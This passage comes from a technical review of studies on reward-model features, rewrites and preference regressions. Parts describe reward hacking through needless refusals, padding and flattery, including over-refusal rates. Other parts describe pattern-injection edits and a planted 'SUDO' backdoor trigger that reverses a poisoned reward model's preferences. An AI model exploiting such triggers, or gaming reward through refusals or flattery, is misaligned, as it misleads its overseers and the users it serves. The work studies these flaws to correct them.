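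Zhang and colleagues identified the feature most associated with preferred responses in the safety part of another benchmark, RM-Bench. They multiplied its coefficient by a constant and scored RewardBench 2 again. Scores rose clearly for preferred responses to safety prompts, but barely changed for rejected responses to safety prompts and for all responses to other prompts.

They present this as evidence of precise control over the reward model's preferences. As evidence about constancy it is much weaker, because the result follows from the formula. Multiplying ωᵢ by m changes the reward by

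(m − 1) ωᵢ fᵢ

If ωᵢ is positive and m is greater than 1, the reward rises for every response on which the feature is active and stays the same for every other response, whatever the prompt. The experiment does show where the feature is active. A feature chosen on one benchmark was active mostly on preferred safety responses in a second one. But these results would look the same if adding the feature's property to a text raised the reward in some contexts and lowered it in others.

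Even the finding about activity is coarse, because the comparison group pools rejected safety responses with responses about mathematics, facts and everything else. If the feature were also active on, say, needless refusals of harmless questions, and these made up 3% of the group, the group's overall distribution of activity would barely change.

### Penalising refusal features in *IR³*

Beigi and colleagues tested their features by retraining a language model against them, so their result doesn't follow from the algebra. But it depends on how well their new network reconstructed the original reward. They trained this 98-million-parameter network on 50,000 prompts, each with one response from after RLHF and four from before it.

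They used five existing reward models as ground truth to check the reconstruction. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two scores rank the same responses, ranged from 0.81 for ArmoRM to 0.89 for Ultra-RM. Their introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum across the five models, but in the results it is the maximum.

They repeated each reconstruction with three random seeds and report narrow confidence intervals for these correlations, of 0.01 or 0.02 either way, but they don't report how much the coefficients vary between seeds. A "universal contribution" that changed with the seed would describe only one training run. Agreement with the ground truth is a poor substitute for comparing the coefficients, because two networks that each correlate at 0.89 with the same third score could correlate with each other at as little as 2 × 0.89² − 1 = 0.58.

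Their method of choosing features already favours narrow ones to some extent. For excessive caution, the hacked examples are needless refusals, so the threshold of two standard deviations compares a feature's contribution on those with its contribution on ordinary data. Suppose a general refusal feature contributes 1 to every refusal and 0 to everything else, and a share p of the ordinary responses are refusals. Its mean on ordinary data is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so its score is

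(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

This exceeds 2 only if p, the share of ordinary responses that were refusals, is below 0.2. In that case, the method would flag both the general feature and a feature for needless refusals alone. If p were higher, it could flag only the second. Beigi and colleagues do not report p.

Of the 19 flagged features, seven are for refusal templates, seven for deference and hedging, and five for phrases that invoke safety. In the adversarial version of the method, the new reward is the clean part minus η times the hacking part. This changes a flagged feature's coefficient from ωᵢ, which must be positive, to −ηωᵢ on every prompt.

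The refusal rates after retraining look like evidence that the flagged features were narrower than their labels. The table also gives refusal rates for the other methods tested.

| Method | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original RLHF | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Stronger penalty for straying from the original model | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Penalty on length | 16.8% | 89.0% |
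| InfoRM, an earlier method based on information theory | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Clean reward only | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Adversarial penalty on flagged features | 8.2% | 91.2% |

The adversarial penalty acted differently on harmless and harmful requests. It cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, which means the odds of refusing fell by a factor of 3.4. If the prompts within each group were alike, the same fall in odds would have cut refusals of harmful requests from 89.8% to 72%. Instead, they rose to 91.2%.

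But the same calculation fails for methods that don't select features. It predicts that refusals of harmful requests fall to 85% with the length penalty and 83% with InfoRM, but the actual rates were 89.0% and 90.5%. These refusals hardly changed under any of the methods, perhaps because the language model refuses most blatant requests so firmly that a modest change in reward makes no difference, while many needless refusals are borderline. If so, a penalty on a broad refusal feature could produce the same pattern.

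The penalised features may well have been specific to harmless requests, but the refusal rates can't establish this. The rise from 89.8% to 91.2% is weak evidence because the rates are reported without confidence intervals. If there were 500 harmful prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.4-point rise. Measuring how active the seven template features are on refusals of harmful and harmless requests would be a more direct check and would require no retraining.

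Beigi and colleagues also used the summed contribution of the flagged features to detect hacked responses. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random hacked response gets a higher score than a random normal one, was 0.91 for an artificial test of over-optimisation, 0.88 for padding and 0.86 for excessive caution. The original reward's AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.72 on the same tasks. However, they selected the features for each kind of hacking using examples of that kind, and the results don't show how the padding features behave when the user asked for a long answer.

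### Removing features from middle layers

A more informative test is to zero a feature in a middle layer and run the rest of the network. Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann did this in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, using a reward model based on GPT-J, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters. The reward model was trained on Anthropic's HH dataset, a public collection of about 160,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses.

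They trained an SAE with about 32,000 features on each of layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20. Riggs then took the 2,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reward, used gradients to estimate every feature's effect, and removed the 300 most promising features one at a time to measure their actual effects. Finally, he wrote short completions by hand to test whether text edits based on a feature would change the reward as expected. The post doesn't give the layer of each highlighted example, so it is unclear how much computation lay between the feature and the reward.

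One feature was active on "I don't know". Removing it from a preferred response raised the reward from 4.79 to 6.02, while the reward for the rejected response, on which the feature was inactive, did not change. The increase was larger than the model's average gap between preferred and rejected responses, which was about 1.04. In the handwritten tests, removing the feature raised the reward of every completion on which it was active. This is evidence that the feature's effect has the same sign across contexts, but it comes from only a handful of short completions.

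However, the features did not account for the whole effect of an edit. Answers with punctuation scored higher, which explained some of the differences between the "I don't know" completions. For repeated text, Riggs averaged over five questions and four paraphrases. Removing two features together changed the reward a lot for exact repeats, a little for paraphrased repeats and not at all for the control texts, but a gap in reward remained. For web addresses, removing the five most influential features also left part of the penalty. An auditor who corrected only these features would leave part of each tendency in the reward model.

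One of Riggs's features, from a real reward model, is conjunctive, since it was active on "No problem" only if "Thank you" came earlier. An auditor who took it to be a feature for "No problem" alone would expect the phrase to raise reward after an apology too. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the answer's reward. Removing this feature and three related ones lowered the reward to that of the plain answer in only two of the edited versions.

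In another trick, the assistant says that it was wrong and the user is right. Riggs repeated the test of this trick with questions about Huckleberry Finn, the largest mammal and the number of planets, and found the same effect. These are all short factual questions with undisputed answers. Admitting a mistake might have a different effect in an argument about politics, or when the assistant really was wrong.

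A commenter on the post called the features "very superficial", since people don't generally object to web addresses and a good reward model shouldn't penalise a response just for containing one. Riggs blamed the small base model and the inconsistent dataset, and expected a reward model for ChatGPT to do better. Another commenter counted phrases in the training data. In 940 pairs, "https://" appeared in the rejected response but not the preferred one, and in 199 pairs the reverse was true. For "I don't know", the corresponding counts were 230 and 165.

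These counts show how a fixed coefficient can average over contexts. With no other information, a Bradley-Terry model would learn an effect of ln(199/940) = −1.55 for a web address and ln(165/230) = −0.33 for "I don't know". It would then mispredict about 17% of the pairs where only one response has an address and 42% of those where only one has "I don't know".

The second commenter asked what happens inside the reward model on those exceptions. The model might get them wrong. The address feature might be active and push the reward down while other features push it back up, in which case the feature could have a constant effect even though addresses don't. Or the feature might stay inactive because its real conditions are more complicated than "contains a web address", which would make its label too broad. Riggs didn't test these possibilities. He did accept that the "Thank you" result probably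 came from text unlike anything in the training data, so it may be weak evidence about ordinary responses.

*SAFER* directly compares the effect of one safety feature in two domains in a small experiment. Its SAE takes activations from three quarters of the way up the reward model, so several layers remain before the score. The researchers multiplied the feature's activation by 5 and scored the preferred responses from 20 safety pairs and 20 general chat pairs. The average reward rose by 1.04 on the safety responses and by 0.02 on the chat responses.

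They reasonably conclude that the feature is almost inactive in ordinary chat. But multiplying a near-zero activation by 5 barely changes it, so this experiment can't show whether the feature would have the same effect in chat if it were active there. To test that, they would have to add the same fixed amount to its activation in both domains. The reward could also have fallen on some safety prompts, which the averages wouldn't show.

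### One refusal feature on both sides of the preference data

Most of *SAFER* concerns the training data. The researchers trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons from two safety datasets. For each feature they added up its activation over all preferred responses, h⁺, and over all rejected ones, h⁻, and calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C keeps rare features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative s for their relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that received the top rating.

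The sign of s depends on the mix of prompts, as does the sign of the coefficient of refusal in the two-feature model. Suppose a feature is equally active on every refusal, annotators prefer refusal only for harmful requests, and each pair has one refusal. If we ignore C, s is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6 with 80 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones, and −0.6 with 20 harmful and 80 harmless.

*SAFER* describes feature 13679 as refusal to provide illegal guidance and counts it as positive because it is more active on preferred responses overall. One of the paper's two example pairs is about manipulating election polls with a network of hijacked computers, and the preferred response refuses. The other is about making an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use. In that pair, the rejected response refuses, and the preferred one explains the steps while noting that the law is unclear.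 A fixed positive reward for this feature would help the reward model rank the first pair correctly but hurt its ranking of the second, unless other features compensated.

Feature 11702 has a similar label, about avoiding violence and harm, but a negative s. In one of its examples, the rejected response refuses to give tips on stabbing enemies from behind in the video game *Dark Souls*. In the other, the preferred response declines to write an offensive story about a character with a French accent. The sign doesn't settle this feature's value either, but a negative s would make sense if the feature is active on needless refusals more often than on justified ones. That would fit the idea that SAEs split refusal into narrower features whose labels omit the context.

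The researchers argue that a feature active in both benign and harmful contexts will contribute little to their scores, because its activations on preferred and rejected responses cancel out. They also argue that the GPT-4o ratings remove features with mixed meanings. But the activations cancel out only if the two kinds of context are about equally common, and feature 13679 passed the GPT-4o ratings. The researchers also say they are looking for signals in a particular dataset, not assigning universal labels, which is a much weaker claim than the one in *IR³*.

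To test the features, they scored each training pair by how strongly its preferred response showed the safe features and lacked the unsafe ones, compared with the rejected response. They then reversed the preference labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. With 5% of the labels reversed, the 1-billion-parameter model's safety accuracy fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its chat accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.3%. When they instead reversed the same number of pairs chosen by their gap in reward, accuracy was 77.7% on safety and 57.5% on chat. With randomly chosen pairs, safety accuracy was 92.8%.

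In the opposite experiment, they deleted the pairs with the lowest scores. Deleting 4% of the data raised safety accuracy to 94.2%, a modest gain given that random deletions produced accuracies between 91.2% and 93.0%.

The features clearly identify the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety, but the experiments don't measure what any feature adds to the reward. Each altered dataset produces a new reward model with new internal features, and the researchers compare only the models' overall accuracy. A feature that raises the reward in one context and lowers it in another could still reliably identify the pairs that matter for safety if one context dominates the safety data.

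### Features that shift when the wording changes

A reward model can also change its ranking when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zürich, tests three kinds of change:

- **Paraphrase:** a program finds the five words in each response to which the reward is most sensitive, GPT-4o rewrites them, and the process repeats up to 15 times or until the ranking reverses.
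- **Pattern injection:** the better response gets a sentence such as a warning that it may be harmful, and the worse one gets a sentence of praise.
- **Backdoor trigger:** the prompt gets the word "SUDO", which earlier researchers had planted in one reward model's training data to reverse its preferences.

On Anthropic's HH data, paraphrases reversed 41% of the correct rankings by Skywork-Reward-V2, a recent open model based on Llama-3.1-8B, and injected sentences reversed 36%. The trigger word reversed 92.5% of the poisoned model's correct rankings. Injection isn't fully "semantic-preserving," because a reader who took the warning seriously would have a reason to trust the response less. The labels are also noisy. Before any changes, the Skywork model agreed with them on only 61.9% of HH pairs and 28.4% of pairs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

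The researchers attribute the reversals to "unstable features". For each SAE feature, they take the absolute difference in activation between the two responses of a pair, and call the feature unstable if the average difference shifts a lot when the wording changes. This definition uses only activations, so a feature can be unstable even if its effect on the reward is the same in every context. For example, a feature for warnings will be unstable under injection because the text now contains a warning.

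On the Skywork model, a small classifier using the SAE features distinguished original pairs from paraphrased ones with 94.6% accuracy, while one using the raw hidden vectors reached 50.9%, no better than guessing. But the SAE classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, so some of the shift in the features evidently came from GPT-4o's style.

The researchers tried two corrections. The first, called steering, takes the 200 features whose activation rises most under the change and sets them to almost zero at layer 12 on every input. On the Skywork model and the HH data, steering restored the correct ranking for 29.5% of the paraphrased pairs and 25.2% of the injected ones. It also reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2, which contains none of these changes.

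| Reward model | No steering | Paraphrase, HH | Injection, HH | Paraphrase, TruthfulQA | Injection, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-4B | 83.0 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 59.8 | 58.3 |

The four sets of features were each chosen for a different kind of change or dataset, yet they all cause almost the same loss in a given model. The losses therefore don't prove that the features mislead in one context and help in another. A simpler explanation is that steering also replaces the hidden vector with the SAE's reconstruction of it, which discards the reconstruction error on every input. This would cause about the same loss whichever 200 features the researchers removed. Running the models on the unsteered reconstruction would show how much of the loss comes from the reconstruction alone.

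The second correction leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a small weighted sum of normalised feature activations to its score. The researchers call it adaptive, but the weights are the same for every input and only the activations vary. On the Skywork model, it restored 81.3% of the injected HH pairs, kept 96.1% of the original rankings correct and lowered the RewardBench 2 score only slightly, from 87.0 to 86.4. It still restored 68.7% when the injected sentences were new and used different vocabulary. For the injected phrases, one fixed set of weights seems to work across many contexts.

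It did much worse on paraphrases of the HH pairs, restoring 20.5%. It also worked poorly on several kinds of change at once. On the poisoned model, corrections trained separately restored 26.6% of the paraphrased pairs, 92.0% of the injected ones and 21.3% of those with the trigger word. A single correction trained on all three together restored 17.1%. This is lower than any of the separate results, so the mix of pairs can't explain it. Perhaps the three changes need conflicting coefficients, but insufficient training would have the same effect. On TruthfulQA, the single correction restored 86.6%, so any conflict doesn't appear in every dataset.

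### Making the same edit on different types of prompt

None of these five studies makes the same edit to one feature across different types of prompt and reports the change in reward for each type. Riggs used several prompts, all of one type. The steering experiment in *SAFER* used two types, but the edit was almost zero for one of them. In SARM, the result of any edit to a coefficient follows from the activations.

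The refusal feature in *SAFER* would be a good candidate for the missing test. An experimenter could take refusals of harmful, borderline and harmless requests, subtract the same fixed amount from the feature's activation in each, run the remaining layers, and report the average and spread of the change in reward for each group. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the reward. The SAE would have to be placed earlier than directly before the reward head, because there the changes would be equal by construction.

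Similar changes in all three groups would support a constant effect, and a change of sign between harmful and harmless requests would refute it. The experimenter should also report how active the feature was in each group before the edit. If it is nearly inactive on refusals of harmless requests, it contributes almost nothing to their reward, even if its effect per unit of activation is the same in every group.

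## Experiments that change one attribute of the text

An experimenter can also test an attribute's effect without an SAE, by editing the text. They rewrite a response to change one attribute, such as its length, its politeness or whether it agrees with the user, and compare the reward model's scores for the two versions. This needs only the scores, so it works even on models whose weights are secret. If the difference is about the same on every kind of prompt, the attribute has a constant effect. Most researchers report an average over all their prompts, which can't show whether the effect varies between them.

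### How an average hides a reversal

Write Y(1) for a version of a response that has the attribute and Y(0) for a version that lacks it but is otherwise identical. The average effect over all prompts X is

τ = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

where E means the average. The context-specific effect τ_c is the same average over only the prompts in context c. If context c makes up a share p_c of the prompts, then τ = Σ p_c τ_c.

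Suppose turning prose into a bulleted list raises the reward by 2 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other 40%. The average effect is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, which suggests that lists raise the reward slightly, although the effect isn't 0.4 on any prompt. Testing more prompts makes this misleading result look more certain. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.28 to 0.52, which excludes zero. If the 60% and 40% shares were swapped, the average would be −0.4 for the same reward model.

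*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes the average effect among responses that have the attribute from the average effect among those that lack it. Suppose half of the responses in the example are lists, and writers mostly use lists where they help, so that 90% of the lists but only 30% of the prose answers respond to prompts of the first kind. The average effect is then +1.6 for the lists and −0.8 for the prose answers.

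If the effect were the same for every response, these two averages would be equal. Reber and colleagues find that they can differ substantially in real reward models, which is evidence against a constant effect. But the difference doesn't show which contexts matter, and part of it may come from the edits. For example, an instruction to lengthen an answer might add 100 words, while an instruction to shorten one might remove 30.

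### Why one rewrite is not enough

The simplest way to estimate an attribute's effect is to compare the average rewards of responses with and without it. Early evidence of length bias came from this kind of comparison. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots reward against length for 4,000 outputs of a language model and finds a strong correlation. But longer answers may also be more complete or better written, and the reward model may be responding to those qualities instead.

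Ordinary training can't always distinguish a preference for length from a preference for something that comes with length. *RRM* (2024) points out that if 80% of the preferred responses in a dataset are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens.

Rewriting the response keeps most of these other properties fixed, but language models also make changes they weren't asked to make. GPT-4o, which Reber and colleagues used, almost always corrects typos. They tested how much this matters using an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change the opening. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. The rewritten review started with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6. Comparing the two would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the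 score by 2 points.

Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to a vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives an effect of zero, which is the right answer. For a response y that has the attribute, the estimate is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

where Re(y, 0) is the rewrite that removes the attribute and the outer Re puts it back. For a response that lacks the attribute, the order is reversed. Over the whole set of reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the single-rewrite estimate and the simple comparison drifted further from zero.

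Reber and colleagues prove that the average of δ is correct if the unrequested changes follow the same pattern in both directions and their effect on the reward adds to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. The proof fixes one prompt and one response and averages over the random variation in the rewrites, so the method should also give correct averages within each type of prompt. A single δ is still noisy, because the two rewrites may differ in more than the attribute.

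The second assumption is a problem for studying context because it rules out one kind of context dependence in advance. Suppose extra length raises the reward by 1 in plain prose and lowers it by 0.5 in a bulleted list, and the rewriter always produces lists. Both rewritten versions are then lists, so the estimate is −0.5 even for answers that were originally prose. In this case, RATE measures the effect of length in text written by GPT-4o, which may differ from its effect in text that people or other models write.

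### What RATE found

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to the reward models ArmoRM, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM and OffsetBias. NCSOFT developed OffsetBias to remove several suspected biases of FsfairX, including length bias. The simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Length bias improved less from FsfairX to OffsetBias when measured with RATE than with the simple comparison, and the RATE results suggested that OffsetBias may have begun to penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mostly an artefact of simple comparisons.

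Their published samples include eight answers from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from an internet forum, with ArmoRM's score for each version. One answer, a lower-case post about the history of first-person shooter games, scored 0.117 as written, 0.155 after GPT-4o lengthened it and 0.147 after GPT-4o shortened it again. About four fifths of the gain remained after the extra length was removed, and presumably came from tidier writing.

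The other samples show a similar pattern. Between each original and its first rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. Between the two rewrites, the longer version scores higher in five cases and lower in three, and its average lead is 0.002. With only eight answers and noisy rewrites, the three reversals don't prove that the effect of length varies by context. But an average close to zero could come from a model that ignores length or from one that rewards it on half the prompts and penalises it on the rest.

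The results are averages over whole datasets, so they can't distinguish between these two possibilities. Breaking them down by type of prompt could, and it would be cheap because it reuses the existing rewrites and needs only a label for each prompt. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

More recent work uses rewrites mainly to find biases and train them away. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes explanations for the scores of 50 response pairs, filters the explanations with counterfactual edits, and identifies six tricks that might raise a reward model's score without improving the answer. To stop the model from rewarding a trick, the researchers leave the preferred response unchanged, have GPT-4o insert the trick into the rejected one, and fine-tune the model on the edited pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) likewise adds length, lists, jargon or vagueness to rejected responses.

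In these edited pairs, the response with the inserted property always loses. Training on them therefore lowers the property's reward in every context they cover, including any where users want it, unless other examples counteract this. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges this problem for length, noting that people often prefer detailed answers and that some prompts ask for long ones. If a reward model gave length no weight anywhere, the effect of length would be constant, but the model would still misjudge responses to those prompts.

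### Keeping the response and changing the prompt

The reverse experiment keeps the response fixed and changes the prompt. This matters because a property's effect can be stable when the reward model ignores context that it should use. A model that ignored the request would reward refusal equally for harmful and harmless requests, so its coefficient for refusal would be stable across those contexts.

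Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, built a benchmark called Contrast Instructions from pairs of prompts that look alike but need different answers. For example, one prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models, and its partner asks for those in additive models. The reward model must score the right answer to a prompt above the answer to its partner. A model that ignores the prompt ranks the two answers the same way under both prompts, so it is right half the time. Some reward models in 2023 came close to this.

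Reward models based on LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, chose the right answer 53.6% of the time, averaged over four tasks. Three of the researchers, deciding by majority vote on 100 examples, scored 82.8%. The pairs were deliberately hard, so these models may still distinguish, say, a cookery question from a legal one.

A second test kept the answer fixed and asked whether it scored higher with its own prompt than with the similar one. The models managed 49.4%, against 81.7% for people. This result is harder to interpret, because Bradley-Terry training leaves a free constant for each prompt, and a large enough difference between two constants can decide the comparison whatever the answer. One can avoid the problem by combining all four scores:

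[R(A, a) − R(A, b)] − [R(B, a) − R(B, b)]

Here a is the right answer to prompt A, and b is the right answer to prompt B. Any constant that depends only on the prompt cancels within each bracket, and any general advantage of one answer cancels between the brackets. The result measures how much the prompt changes the difference in reward between the two answers, so it is exactly zero for a model that ignores the prompt.

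Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, took pairs of responses from two of the datasets used to train QRM-Llama3-8B and replaced each prompt with random others from the same dataset. The gap between the model's rewards for the two responses stayed centred near its original value. They explain that the same two responses rarely appear under more than one prompt in a training set, so a model can reduce its loss by scoring responses without using the prompt.

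They propose splitting each gap into a part that depends only on the responses and a part that also depends on the prompt. The prompt-free part, d, is the number for which

E[σ(gap − d)] = 1/2

averaged over the prompts that might plausibly have produced those two responses. If the gap is +2 on 60% of these prompts and −2 on 40%, d is about 0.67. It isn't the ordinary average of 0.4, because the logistic function σ gives less weight to extreme values. The remainders are +1.33 and −2.67, so the reversal stays visible.

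Mao and colleagues treat a large prompt-free gap as a sign of prejudice, and their training method delays examples that have one. But some qualities deserve the same reward in almost every context. A coherent response, for example, should score higher than gibberish under nearly any prompt. Random prompts are also an imprecise test, because both responses are usually off-topic and a sensible judge might still prefer the better-written one.

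### Reward models that do read the prompt

Another experiment suggests, at least at first sight, that the prompt hardly matters. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models that estimate whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. They had a language model write several solutions to each problem, let the reward model pick one and measured how often the pick was right. They repeated this with the problem removed from the reward model's input or replaced by a different one. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of maths problems.

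| Reward model | No selection | Right problem | No problem | Wrong problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring final outcomes, best of 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring each step, best of 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Without the problem, the two Llama models kept about three quarters of their benefit. With the wrong problem, they lost all of it and did slightly worse than no selection, so they evidently use the problem when there is one. A worked solution usually repeats the important numbers, which may be why a model can score it reasonably well on its own. Removing the prompt therefore understates how much the model uses it.

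Xu and colleagues conclude that these models check consistency instead of understanding the problem, but their results also allow a more favorable interpretation. Changing the numbers in the problem affected the rewards more than removing the problem did. It should, since a correct solution to the old problem is usually wrong for the new one.

General reward models also score a response lower when it is paired with the wrong prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored responses under their own prompts and under four random ones. The response's own prompt gave the highest score in 94% to 97% of cases, where chance would be 20%. When a fixed, generic reply replaced the response, the original prompt won at chance level, so the result doesn't come from some prompts raising the score of any response. Three paraphrases of the prompt accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variance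 in scores.

This seems to contradict the stable gaps that Mao and colleagues found, but both results would follow if the reward were roughly a score for relevance plus a score for the response alone. Suppose two answers about baking bread score 5 and 3 under a question about bread, and 1 and −1 under a question about tax. Both answers score 4 points higher under the bread question, but the gap between them stays at 2 because the prompt changes only their relevance scores, and by the same amount. If rewards worked this way, a scorecard would show stable effects for properties such as length and tone, even where users want different things.

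*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to score identical responses under prompts that differ only in a demographic attribute, which should not affect the scores. Responses written for the prompt with a white user scored 0.331 higher under that prompt than under the prompt with a black user. Responses written for the prompt with a black user also scored higher under the prompt with a white user, but only by 0.153.

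A constant for each prompt would produce the same difference for both groups of responses, so the average, 0.242, may be mostly such a constant. It would not affect which response wins under a given prompt. The remaining 0.089 in either direction is a bonus for responses written for the prompt being scored. This bonus can affect training because it changes which response to a prompt gets the highest reward. The responses in this comparison needed no change when the attribute was swapped, so the bonus goes to subtler differences in content. In this case, the effect would be more constant in an ideal reward model than in the real one.

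### The shape of the length effect

Even if extra length always raised the reward, the size of the effect could depend on how long the answer already was. Suppose each doubling of an answer's length adds 0.5 to the reward. Another 50 words then add 0.5 for a 50-word answer but only 0.085 for a 400-word answer. A study that treats length as either "longer" or "shorter", as RATE does, averages over these cases. The effect of length could also appear to differ between two reward models because one was tested on short answers and the other on long ones.

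Correlations can't reveal this shape. Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the values, so it is 1 for both a rising straight line and a rising curve that flattens out. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* criticises some earlier debiasing methods for relying on such simple linear measures.

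There is some indirect evidence that reward does not change linearly with length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a probe, a small model that reads a property from a network's internal activity, to correct the treatment of length in reward models whose developers had tried to train out length bias and had apparently overcorrected. On one model, the correction changed the reward by less than 10% for responses of up to about 2,000 characters and by up to 20% for longer ones. On others, it grew roughly in proportion to length. If the probe is accurate, the overcorrection varies with length differently in different models. But the probe's correction is only an estimate of the bias, and nobody lengthened a response in steps to see how the reward changed.

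The effect of changing a text's length also depends on which words are added or removed. In the maths experiments of Xu and colleagues, cutting the second half of a solution often changed the reward more than cutting the first half, though both cuts remove half of the steps. If each unit of length had a fixed effect on reward, the two cuts would change it by similar amounts.

### What else a rewrite changes

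Rewriting a response twice, first to change an attribute and then to change it back, removes the influence of unrequested changes only if the second rewrite keeps them. It did in one of the sentiment examples from Reber and colleagues, where the original response asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". Told to make this more positive, GPT-4o answered the question instead, and ArmoRM's score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. When GPT-4o made the text negative again, it kept the answer, and the score was 0.094. Comparing the two rewrites therefore attributes only 0.014 of the 0.031 increase to sentiment, which correctly excludes most of it.

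In the other example, the response listed what a degree in criminal justice enables a graduate to do. The first rewrite made the sentiment negative by listing what the graduate would be *unable* to do. This also made a true statement false, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored both the positive tone and the truth, and the score returned to 0.109. RATE attributes the whole 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment. It would therefore show a strong preference for positive sentiment in a reward model that scored only accuracy on prompts like this one, and no preference on prompts where the rewrite leaves the facts unchanged.

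Automatic checks catch some bad edits. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models to rely less on shortcuts, rejects an edited response if it shares too few words with the original and, in some domains, if the numbers have changed. The degree example could pass both checks because changing "able" to "unable" alters only one word and no numbers. DynaCF also shortens a preferred response only if it is much longer than the rejected one. This keeps the edits relevant to length bias, but the measured effects cover only those longer responses.

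Some attributes cover more than one behavior. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the instruction for flattery is to make the response more agreeable, which can mean endorsing the user's view or copying the user's wording. A reward model might reward copied wording in every context but reward endorsement only when the user is right. The measured effect of "flattery" would then depend on which of the two the rewriter used.

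Editing the text can't directly test the coefficient of an SAE feature, because an edit usually changes several features at once. For example, length might have a steady effect on reward through other features, even if the feature labelled "long answer" has a coefficient of almost zero.

An experimenter with access to the reward model could connect edits to coefficients by running the SAE on both versions of each text and comparing the two scorecards. If an edit raised the reward on one type of prompt and lowered it on another, the comparison would show whether the edit had activated different features or whether the reversal came from the part of the reward that the scorecard leaves out.

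## Regressions on human preference data

Annotators may like jokes in one kind of conversation and dislike them in another. Researchers can look for such differences without a reward model by fitting a regression that predicts annotators' choices from properties of the responses. Each property gets a coefficient, which researchers can compare between datasets, types of conversation or annotators.

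Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared seven preference datasets in this way in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. The datasets include Anthropic's HH data and votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. PRISM contains conversations about values and controversial topics, and Community Alignment is a later collection with a similar aim. The others are Reddit comments with their upvotes, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the preference mixture used to train the open model Tulu 3.

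### How the regressions work

Movva and colleagues also use an SAE, but they train it on differences between text embeddings rather than on a reward model's hidden states. An OpenAI embedding model turns each response into a vector of 1,536 numbers that captures much of its meaning, and one response's vector is subtracted from the other's. The SAE has only 32 features, of which about four are active on an average pair. A feature's activation is positive when response A has more of the property and negative when B does.

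GPT-5 describes each feature after reading five pairs that strongly activate it. A smaller model then judges which response in other pairs has more of the described property. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its activations.

For each remaining feature j they fit a separate logistic regression:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βⱼzⱼ + γℓ)

Here zⱼ is the feature's activation and ℓ is the difference in word count, both rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The order of the two responses is random, so α should be close to zero, which leaves a Bradley-Terry model whose reward has two terms. Raising zⱼ by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that A wins by exp(βⱼ). To make the results easier to read, the paper also reports how much the predicted win rate changes when a response has more of the property than the other response, at equal length.

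A regression on all the features together had an average AUROC of 0.672 on five of the datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B and 0.5 for guessing. The gap between the regression and the reward model varied widely across datasets. On LMArena, the regression reached 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so fixed weights on a few features captured 93% of the reward model's advantage over guessing. On HH, the regression reached 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so the features captured only 30% of that advantage.

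### Signs that reverse between datasets

Four of the datasets have a feature for refusing or for complying with a harmful request.

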